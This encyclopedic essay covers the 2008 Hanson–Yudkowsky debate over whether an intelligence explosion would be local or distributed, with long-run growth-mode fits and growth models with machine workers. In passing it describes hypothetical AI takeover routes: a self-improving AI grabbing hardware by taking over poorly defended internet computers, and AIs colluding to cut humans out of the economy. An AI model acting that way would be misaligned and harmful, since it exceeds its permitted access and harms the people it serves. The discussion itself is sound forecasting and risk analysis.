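# Robin Hanson's distributed brain-emulation economy as an alternative to a local intelligence explosion

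## The 2008 debate and the question of locality

An intelligence explosion is a process in which a machine that can improve its own design becomes more intelligent, and so better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In a local explosion, the gains stay inside one project, which overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can respond. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects a large population of machine minds that compete, trade, copy each other's innovations and speed up together, much as firms in an economy do. His preferred candidates for these minds are whole-brain emulations, which he calls ems. An em is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain that behaves as that person would.

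Hanson defended this picture in a long public argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Reason's contributor page, *Robin Hanson*, also lists him as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they traded opening posts in June 2008 and argued at length in November and December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller on brain emulation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, collects the posts and some of the comments.

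Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person in June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reported that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. He put little weight on the swing, because twenty fewer people voted the second time and contrarians usually win such debates. The motion concerned the first movers' share of the new world and barely addressed how much faster the world as a whole would grow.

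### What each side claimed

Yudkowsky feared a fast, local event he called "foom", in which one AI would improve itself until it was far more capable than everything around it. His post "Recursive Self-Improvement" put the timescale at weeks or hours, where others might think of years or decades. By the end, the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including machinery built molecule by molecule.

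His reasoning starts with the human brain, which natural selection built over hundreds of millions of years. Brains then produced writing, science and engineering, and each discovery made others easier, but nobody has yet been able to use those discoveries to redesign the brain itself. Suppose, however, that programmers ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and that the AI's own memory uses the old method. The AI can install the new method in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory.

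Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total collected grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t the number of years. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). He used these equations to show what happens when the output of a process becomes its input, but did not think equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

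Such a loop can also stall. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, revised some of its own rules of thumb, worked noticeably better for a while and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky compared the two cases to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if each leads to 1.0006 more. He expected an AI either to stay flat or to shoot upward. Growth at a pace that people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. A slow improver could also cross the threshold through a sudden gain in hardware, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting many more.

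Hanson also expected an enormous acceleration. He extrapolated from earlier growth modes, the long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and guessed that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky took the current doubling time to be sixteen years, so growth would be some 200 to 800 times faster. The transition would last a few years and could well come within the century. Hanson expected the whole world economy to speed up together, including suppliers, customers and rivals, and denied that one machine or team would accelerate this much while everyone else stayed at the old pace.

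### Speed, locality and which technology comes first

The debate mixes three questions that readers often confuse: how fast growth will become, how much of the gain one project will keep, and whether brain emulations or programmed AI will arrive first.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much about speed. In his post "Setting the Stage" of 18 November 2008, Hanson listed seven points on which they seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson objected to the "local" part of foom, while most critics objected to the "fast" part.

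On 30 November Hanson wrote that the hardest thing to believe was the growth rate, an AI that might double its ability in an hour. A week later he called locality the real sticking point. The two objections are connected, because the speed troubled him for outrunning rivals' ability to catch up or react. A project one week ahead of its nearest competitor would have a lead of about 18 percent if ability doubled every month, but 168 doublings if it doubled every hour. The outcome also depends on how well rivals can copy improvements. Rivals who can copy each improvement as it appears will keep up with a very fast leader, and rivals who cannot copy anything may lose to a slow one.

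The same post contains the best-known numbers of the debate. Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10 percent. Yudkowsky gave no number himself in his printed reply and only credited the idea to Good. Hanson's estimate applies only to this narrow scenario, not to the danger from AI in general.

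Hanson thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed only modestly about whether brain emulations or directly programmed AI would arrive first. He projected that emulation would take about two to six decades, putting its arrival roughly between 2028 and 2068. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that direct programming was many decades from success, so he guessed that emulations would come first. Yudkowsky expected programmers to succeed sooner. He grouped copying the brain with large neural networks, as ways of building a mind without understanding one, although he conceded that copying would eventually work.

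Events so far count against the em forecast. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. The essay judges Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008 and names the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who revisited some of the old arguments in 2018, as the new leading advocate of a gradual takeoff. That judgement is fair about which technology would arrive first, but it has less force against Hanson's claim about locality, which he also made for ordinary AI software without ems.

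The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013) when the book came out, doubted a premise that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, that superintelligence would arrive. He agreed with Hanson that if it did, it would arrive gradually and from many places at once. But he observed that very intelligent people do not seem to make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The first observation is weak evidence about software, because people cannot rewrite their own neurons, whereas Yudkowsky supposed that an AI could rewrite itself.

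### Would improvements spread?

Locality is the degree to which the gains from an improvement stay with the project that made it instead of spreading through the economy. Yudkowsky explained why he expected it to be high in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He argued that two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can simply paste the other's concept into its own code. Sharing concepts is even harder if the AIs have different designs. He pointed to the AI research of the day, in which programmers shared databases of examples but hardly ever bought learned knowledge to plug into a new system. Code improvements would be just as hard to share, because an AI can alter its own source code far more easily than it can package the change for an AI built on other principles.

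He also doubted that AIs would specialize and need one another. A system that did biology research the way a human does would need most of the machinery of a general mind, and could then learn other jobs.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had wrongly generalised from visionaries with private theories of the mind, who have little reason to make their work compatible with anyone else's, whereas companies with customers do. He argued that someone who works alone from scratch seldom beats a group that shares its parts, and that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible styles, then converge as users learn what works and popular approaches become standards.

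Hanson's argument relied on a distinction between a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning its many small modular features, including what it knows. In "Wrapping Up" he described an industry in which most developers follow common architectural standards, share content, and improve their products mainly by adding more of it. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead of the others. For foom to happen, a single team would have to find many deep architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's power would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

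Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had much evidence on this point. Yudkowsky was describing a small research field with few products, and Hanson was asking readers to imagine an industry with shared standards. But they had at least identified a factual question, which was how much AI progress comes from a few large insights that one team can keep to itself and how much comes from many small gains that spread to other teams.

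Yudkowsky argued that even if Hanson was right and no AI pulled ahead of the other AIs, together they might still pull ahead of humanity, since biological brains cannot install the improvements that the machines trade among themselves. Unless the AIs valued people, he thought, they would find it trivially easy to agree to cut such slow and defenceless creatures out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace with each other, and would not want to threaten those institutions by plundering one class of owners. If Hanson is right about locality, there is no danger of a single AI conquering everyone, but whether humans keep their place in the resulting economy depends on how well his argument about institutions holds up.

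### The dispute over method

Much of the exchange concerned how to make such predictions. Hanson preferred to apply concepts that many researchers had already tested on more ordinary cases. He argued in "Test Near, Apply Far" that new theories are easy to invent, so they should pass tests where data are plentiful before anyone trusts them about the distant future. In his view, the economics of growth and innovation had passed such tests, but Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" had not. Yudkowsky used that term for any process that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities.

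Yudkowsky conceded that past averages predict better than detailed stories when the new case resembles the old ones. When the causes themselves change, he argued, the averages become unreliable, and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. His standard example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. The record fits a law about calendar time, but it fits equally well a law about money spent on chip factories or about the effort of engineers who think at a fixed human speed. These versions make different predictions only when the engineers themselves run on the chips and get faster with every generation, and no one can tell from past data which version will hold. He similarly objected that Hanson's list of past transitions came very close to assuming its conclusion by putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving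 AI in one category.

Hanson replied that models with runaway growth are easy to build, because a model that includes only two quantities that speed each other up will produce it. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors change together, with several feedback loops that speed growth and other forces that slow it, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps. He also asked, fairly, what data supported Yudkowsky's ideas if the historical record did not. Yudkowsky admitted that it had not occurred to him to derive testable predictions about history from his theory, and he thought the connection between the theory and evidence such as fossils or growth rates was too complicated to allow many.

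Yudkowsky also made a good point. He had read Hanson's own paper on growth with machine workers and found that it made em labour cheaper over time without considering minds that think faster than people. He asked what rule made that model "vetted" and his own not. Hanson said that he had started from one of the simplest standard models, in which a single quantity of labour represents both the number of workers and their speed. Yudkowsky objected that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century. Hanson granted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately, but he never stated a rule for telling acceptable extensions of old models from unacceptable ones. His preference for tested tools is a sensible guard against persuasive stories, but it helps much less in deciding whether a tool still works on minds that can be copied and sped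 up. He was not dogmatic about his own extrapolation, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would not continue roughly as it had.

Each question in the debate needs different evidence. Long-run growth history and economic models are evidence about speed, but not much about who collects the gains. The record of past inventions and of AI firms is useful for judging locality, in particular how long leaders kept their lead and how quickly rivals learned what they were doing. Progress in brain scanning, and experiments on how closely language models imitate people, are evidence about which kind of mind comes first and how human it will be. A constructed scenario such as Hanson's em society can show whether a future is internally consistent, though not that it is likely. Surveys, job data and output figures measure the present pace of change. Moral and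 legal arguments concern what people should want or guard against, whichever man was right about the facts. In interview notes published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson said he would be influenced by examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and by important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress.

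## What the record of long-run economic growth suggests

Hanson based his forecast of a world economy that doubles every few weeks on a curve he fitted to two million years of estimated output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised several times up to December 2000, he described history as a short series of growth modes and asked what would follow if the next change of mode resembled the earlier ones.

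### The data and the fitted curves

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists have to reconstruct it. Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who combined estimates of world population with estimates of income per person. According to an article on the website of the research group Equitable Growth, DeLong estimated incomes before 1820 by assuming that population grew faster when production rose further above subsistence, then working back from population growth to income. In the later data, an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. Because incomes stayed near subsistence for most of history, the ancient part of the series mostly reflects population.

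For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson dropped DeLong's figures, which came from a single source published in 1960. He substituted genetic estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. In *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), notes for a graduate course, DeLong introduces his own longest-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

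Hanson first tried a plain sum of exponentials:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/d₁) + A₂·2^(t/d₂) + …

W is world product, each d is the doubling time of one mode, and each A sets that mode's size at the starting date. A fast mode can start out tiny and grow for a long time before it visibly affects the total. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, and their doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows.

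He therefore combined the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is very large, C is the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly to the new mode. When a is close to zero, the two modes complement each other and the switch is slow. With this formula Hanson needed only three modes, and the average error was 1.7 percent. Output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The fitted a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor. For industry it was 0.094, which fits because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

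The three-mode fit gives doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. People often quote the last figure as 15 years, which was roughly the actual doubling time when Hanson wrote. In the fit, the economy was then still in the middle of a slow transition toward 6.3 years, and the contribution of industry would overtake that of the older mode only in 2020.

Under the CES formula, the growth rate when one mode overtakes another is the average of the two modes' rates. The fit therefore implies a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, falling to 12.5 years in 2020. However, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output in 2019 at twice its 2000 level, a doubling time of 19 years. Growth was not heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, and forecasts that start from that figure look too fast.

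### From past jumps to the next one

The extrapolation assumes that the next jump will shorten the doubling time by about as much as an earlier one did. The move from foraging to farming shortened it by a factor of about 246 (224,000 / 909). The factor for the move to industry depends on which doubling time is used for the industrial economy.

| Industrial doubling time | Jump from farming to industry | Next doubling time if the jump is like farming's | Next doubling time if the jump is like industry's |
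|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years (observed) | 61-fold | 22 days | 90 days |
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 144-fold | 9 days | 16 days |

The lower row produced the paper's headline forecast of a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. Hanson brought the argument to a wider audience in 2008 with *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He started from the 15-year figure, assumed a jump of between 60-fold and 250-fold, and gave the same range as in the debate, a week to a month. Those inputs actually give three weeks to three months. He added that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. In later writing he has described a transition of about a decade, after which the economy doubles every few months or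 faster. This later doubling time agrees better with the observed growth rate.

To estimate when the jump will come, Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in each mode. The essay gives nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make the next transition already overdue. He also considered an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the transition would come around 2075. Other ways of counting in Hanson's paper give dates from 1963 to 2162, a range too wide to help much in judging whether the jump will come this century.

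Hanson tested the method by fitting his curves to the data up to 1900 and predicting the next hundred years. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the arrival of industry about forty years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, however, was almost the same as the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of timing.

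This test is easier than it looks, because industry was well under way by 1900 and the curve only had to continue it. Predicting a growth mode that has not yet appeared is harder. Someone in 1700 who knew the foraging and farming rates and expected another 246-fold jump would have forecast a doubling time of 3.7 years. That is four times too fast, but far closer to the truth than farming's doubling time of 900 years. This gives some support for taking the extrapolation seriously, but it is only one success, and the example assumes that the forecaster already expected a jump.

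### Did growth jump, or did it accelerate smoothly?

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had sped up more or less continuously, because a larger population has more ideas and the resulting technology supports a still larger population. On this reading, farming and industry are not separate growth modes with their own speeds.

Roodman put the idea in a general form during a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), a long review of the evidence. If y is the size of the economy, its growth rate is

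g = s·y^B

where s is a constant. When B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. Kremer found B close to 1, which means that the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. For any B above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's estimate for world product since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, so each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the last.

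Roodman added random shocks to the model to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Projected economic output still reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a range of 16 years on either side. He did not take this literally, because innovations need time to spread and natural resources may run out. In one of his simulations, resource depletion turned the explosion into a collapse. He concluded that the path of the world economy is unstable and that the range of possible futures is very wide.

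Simple curves of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The smooth curve that Hanson tried for comparison went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for his own curves. But his curves have eight adjustable parameters, and Paul Christiano objected in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that this is many more than a simple hyperbola has. A model with many more parameters ought to fit better, so the better fit alone is weak evidence that the modes are real.

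Roodman's tests count partly in Hanson's favor. He fitted his model to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990 the observations have been unusually low. Steady acceleration with random shocks should not produce such runs, and Roodman accepted that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The low values since 1990 are also a problem for Hanson, whose three-mode fit predicted faster growth than occurred.

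Garfinkel doubted that the ancient data could support either curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. Christiano agreed that the data from AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to help, since misjudging the population in AD 1 by a factor of 1.5 could remove the apparent speed-up. He still preferred continuous acceleration as the simpler hypothesis, and thought only farming offered an obvious reason for a sharp break, because it lets people expand their food supply in a way that foraging does not.

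Garfinkel leaned toward a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, which he took to be the view of most prominent economic historians. He pointed out that the key inventions came disproportionately from Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. This is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on the number of people having ideas. He agreed with Hanson only in part, because he suspected that growth in earlier eras was irregular, with a rough ceiling but no steady doubling time.

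The estimated doubling time for foraging is especially doubtful. Hanson's starting figure of ten thousand people came from genetic evidence, and one participant in the discussion warned that genetic studies estimate "effective population size", a measure of diversity that can fall even while the number of people rises. But even a large error in the starting figure would change the forecast only moderately. If there were a hundred thousand people two million years ago, and four million when farming began, the foraging doubling time would be about 376,000 years, the jump to farming would be about 410-fold, and the forecast would fall from 22 days to 13. The assumption that the population grew at a steady rate over those two million years is weaker than the starting figure, because a handful of estimates cannot show steady growth.

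Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, compared the two readings in *A note on historical economic growth*. He thought there was a good chance of explosive growth this century under either reading, although his case would be somewhat weaker if the growth-mode reading were right. He noted that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but he called Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

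### How much can two or three jumps support?

The estimated size of the next jump depends heavily on how one divides up the past. If the unexplained 58-year term in the four-term fit was a real growth mode, the Industrial Revolution consisted of one jump of about 15-fold and another of about 4-fold. Repeating either would give a doubling time of one year or four years, rather than weeks. In a June 1998 mailing-list announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

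The estimated chance of another jump within a century depends on whether time is measured in doublings or years. The essay's figures add up to 26 doublings and two jumps, or one jump per thirteen doublings. At 15 years per doubling, a century contains between six and seven doublings, which gives a chance of about 40 percent. Measured in years, two jumps in two million years give a chance of one in ten thousand per century. Measuring in doublings makes more sense if economic activity produces new modes, because a modern century has far more of it than a prehistoric one. But the counts alone can't establish that cause. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the odds of at least one more jump ever happening above 50 percent.

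Hanson only sketched the causes. His paper suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy produces more attempts to find one. Either idea would explain why each mode lasted for a similar number of doublings. Roodman objected that the fitted equation includes neither mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago and have been growing on a fixed timetable ever since.

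If new growth modes begin as small, fast-growing parts of the old economy, observers might be able to spot one early. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He tentatively suggested that specialists sharing knowledge were the core of the industrial mode. By the same reasoning, computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years when he wrote, was a candidate for the next mode. He also warned that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all slow down when they run into its limits. Observers therefore cannot tell from fast growth alone whether something will transform the economy or level off.

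The growth record can therefore suggest the rough size of a future speed-up and, much more loosely, its date, but not its cause. Hanson admitted in the IEEE Spectrum essay that economists do not really know how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. He based his case for machine intelligence as the next cause on labor's share of income. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while sectors such as energy, farming and transport are each only a few percent of the economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would not change overall growth much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, unless machines can replace human workers. Whether machines could raise growth to the speeds in the table is a question for growth theory.

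### Farming and industry, or life and brains?

Hanson defended his use of past transitions in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. The title refers to the distinction psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew between predicting a case from its own details (the inside view) and from the statistics of similar cases (the outside view). Hanson argued that people rely too much on inside views and forget how quickly errors pile up in a detailed scenario. The similar cases he used were the transitions to animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

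Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the choice of cases largely decides the answer. Another writer had grouped the same forecast with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have never come true. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". His objection is fair, though it applies equally to the cases he preferred.

In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky had complained that farming "sets too low a standard" for a machine that can improve its own intelligence. He thought the right comparisons were the origin of life and the appearance of human brains, because each introduced a new and more powerful way of producing complex designs, whereas farmers and factory owners had the same kind of brain as the foragers before them. Life and later humans took over the world, and he saw no reason to expect less from a machine that redesigned its own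 mind.

Hanson agreed that the earliest transitions were extremely unequal. In his collection with Yudkowsky, he wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. The gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, helped by shared standards. He expected such leaks to limit the winners of the next transition too.

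Figures for total world output cannot settle this disagreement over who gains, and Yudkowsky's cases do not provide a competing estimate of speed. There is no output series for the origin of life, and for the era of animal brains Hanson had only a measure of brain size, which he admitted was not directly comparable with economic growth. His usable numbers come from farming and industry, when people who could watch and copy one another changed how they worked. If the next transition replaces the human mind as the source of new ideas, the economic record contains no earlier example of such a change.

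## Growth models in which machines do human work

A growth model can describe an economy with machine workers even though none has existed. Economists have known since at least David Ricardo's writing in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could drastically change wages and population. Yet most machines since then have made human labor more valuable. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson announced a model that allows for both effects. He revised it until 2001 under the title *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

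### Hanson's equations

Hanson started from a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labor, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to its input. If α is 0.25, one percent more labor raises output by a quarter of a percent. To rule out runaway growth, Hanson made the exponents add up to less than one, so that doubling every input less than doubles output.

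Labor has two sources, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to do the same work. A machine worker costs the same as any other computer, a price P that falls at a steady rate d. Nobody will buy one unless it earns enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

yearly earnings of a machine = (I + d) · P

where I is the interest rate. While P is high, a machine would have to earn more than a human wage, so nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers still make people more productive, and wages rise along with output per person. Once P has fallen far enough, investors build machine workers until each one earns only this amount, and people who do the same work cannot earn more. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about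 35 percent. The human wage can then be at most about $40,000 a year. Two years later the limit is $20,000, and after ten years it is about $1,200. A higher interest rate would raise all three figures, but they would still halve every two years.

The model gives one steady growth rate g before machine workers appear and another once they do:

before: g = (a + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

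Here a is the growth rate of general technology and n is that of the human population. Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1 percent, n = 1.5 percent, and computer prices that halve every two years. With these values, annual growth rises from 4.3 percent, which doubles the economy every 16 years, to 45 percent, which doubles it every 18 months. The numerator grows fivefold, from 0.021 to 0.104, because fast-improving computers now do the work that people did. The denominator falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, because investors can now add workers as well as equipment.

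These results depend heavily on the inputs. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9 percent before and 4.3 percent after, so nearly all of the tenfold speed-up comes from cheaper hardware. Hanson also found that raising the three exponents by a fifth cut the new doubling time to less than six months. The model gives a good reason to expect faster growth, but it can't establish how much faster.

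Even an 18-month doubling time is far longer than the weeks or months that Hanson projected from past growth modes. In the paper, he cited an early version of that projection, in which the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, but no such change has occurred.

### A small example

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler economy, where annual output is the square root of the product of equipment and workers. With 400 units of equipment and 100 human workers, output is 200 units a year. Half goes to the workers, who earn 1 unit of output each, and half to the owners of the equipment, who earn 0.25 units of output per unit of equipment. Savers invest a fifth of output every year, and technology never improves.

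Without machine workers, growth starts at 5 percent and then slows. By the time savers have built up 1,600 units of equipment, output has only doubled and growth has fallen to 2.5 percent, because the same 100 people have to operate four times as much equipment. Their wage has also doubled, to 2.

Now suppose firms can build a machine worker for 4 units. It has to earn 4 × 0.25 = 1 to be worth buying, which is the human wage. Investors therefore buy machines as well as equipment. When they have added 100 machines and another 400 units of equipment, both inputs have doubled and so has output. Growth stays at 5 percent, but the wage remains 1 because any firm that had to pay a person more would buy a machine instead.

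If the price of a machine then falls to 1 unit, investors build more machines until the wage is 0.5 and each unit of investment earns 0.5. Growth rises to 10 percent. The wage falls less than the machine's price because the return on investment rises. In Hanson's steady state the interest rate is constant, so wages fall in proportion to the price.

### Who gains

Suppose the machines still cost 4 units and investors continue until the economy has 8,000 units of equipment and 1,900 machine workers. Output is now 4,000. The 100 people together earn 100 in wages, or 2.5 percent of output, down from half before the machines arrived. The other 3,900 goes to the owners of the machines and equipment. If the 100 people own everything in equal shares, each has an income of 40. If ownership is unequal, a person who owns nothing still has an income of 1.

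Hanson also concluded that human incomes can rise quickly while wages collapse, provided that people keep a steady fraction of the capital. They could own the machines directly or lend money to independent machine minds that repay it from their wages. Those minds would fare much worse on average, because investors would build them so fast that their numbers would outgrow output and consumption per mind would fall.

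Hanson considered two ways human wages might hold up. In one, customers might want some services from a real person, if only for status. If such work kept an exponent of 0.05, wages would keep rising with total output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

The other possibility comes from a version of the model in which people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest first and work upward. The human wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the job that computers are about to take. Suppose this advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. Hanson calculated that computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years if their price halved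 every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year. Output per person would more than double, but the wage would fall by a quarter, because computer earnings would drop to a quarter while the human advantage only tripled. Wages can avoid this decline only if the human advantage keeps rising across the remaining jobs, without an upper limit.

### Growth that feeds on itself

In all these versions technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes. Hanson tried one variation in which the economy learns by doing. General technology improves with all past output, and computers get cheaper as the total number produced rises. The growth rate becomes

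g = α·n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where φ measures how strongly technology responds to experience and ψ how strongly computer prices do. Hanson set φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89, which reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time when human labor's exponent α is 0.25. He then let computers take over a little of labor's role, which lowers α and raises γ by the same amount. At α = 0.241 the economy doubles every 13 months. At 0.24 the bottom of the fraction is negative, no steady growth rate exists, and growth accelerates without limit.

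With fixed technological progress, lowering α to 0.241 would only have shortened the doubling time to 14 years. Hanson therefore had a model of runaway growth ten years before he told Yudkowsky that such models are easy to build. He set it aside because he did not want readers to blame his dramatic results on peculiar assumptions. In this model, the whole economy's experience drives the improvement and everyone shares the result, so it does not describe a local intelligence explosion.

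Ten years later, in "Fund UberTool?", the opening essay of his collection with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked what it would take for one firm to run such a loop alone. He imagined a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He noted that groups of tools do sometimes improve one another very quickly, but that these bursts usually run out, and that at most three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. On this view, a foom needs a feedback loop much stronger than the effects that normally exhaust such loops.

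Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepted that the strength of the loop was the main question. He had already complained that Hanson's growth model left out faster minds. He now added that it left out smarter ones, and so could not show whether a smarter mind would design a still smarter one. He wanted to know the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better an AI becomes at improving AI when it spends its effort on improving itself. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile and used k for the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

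If k is below one, progress fizzles out. For example, if the gain from an amount of work is only its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.9, and adding that to the original effort raises the next result by just 0.1 percent. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, because any single AI contributes little compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above one, a single AI can pull ahead of everyone else.

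Yudkowsky expected a high k, mainly because of human evolution. The evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as that of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. This is some evidence against a fizzle but weaker evidence for an explosion, because evolved brains did not design their successors, and the time evolution took may be a poor guide to how hard the work is for engineers. Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary record greatly oversimplified and presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

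### The modern condition

Economists now treat the question with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by one percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the idea to AI research. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency: when A doubles, developers need half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. Let Ȧ be the speed at which A improves, and C the capability of the models. With a constant number of researchers and chips, progress continues to accelerate by itself if

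ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(x, y) is the elasticity of x with respect to y. The first term measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. It is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. The product after it measures the new loop, in which better algorithms give more capable models and those models find better algorithms. AI that can do all of the research is therefore not enough for an explosion, as Good assumed it would be, if new ideas become harder to find quickly enough.

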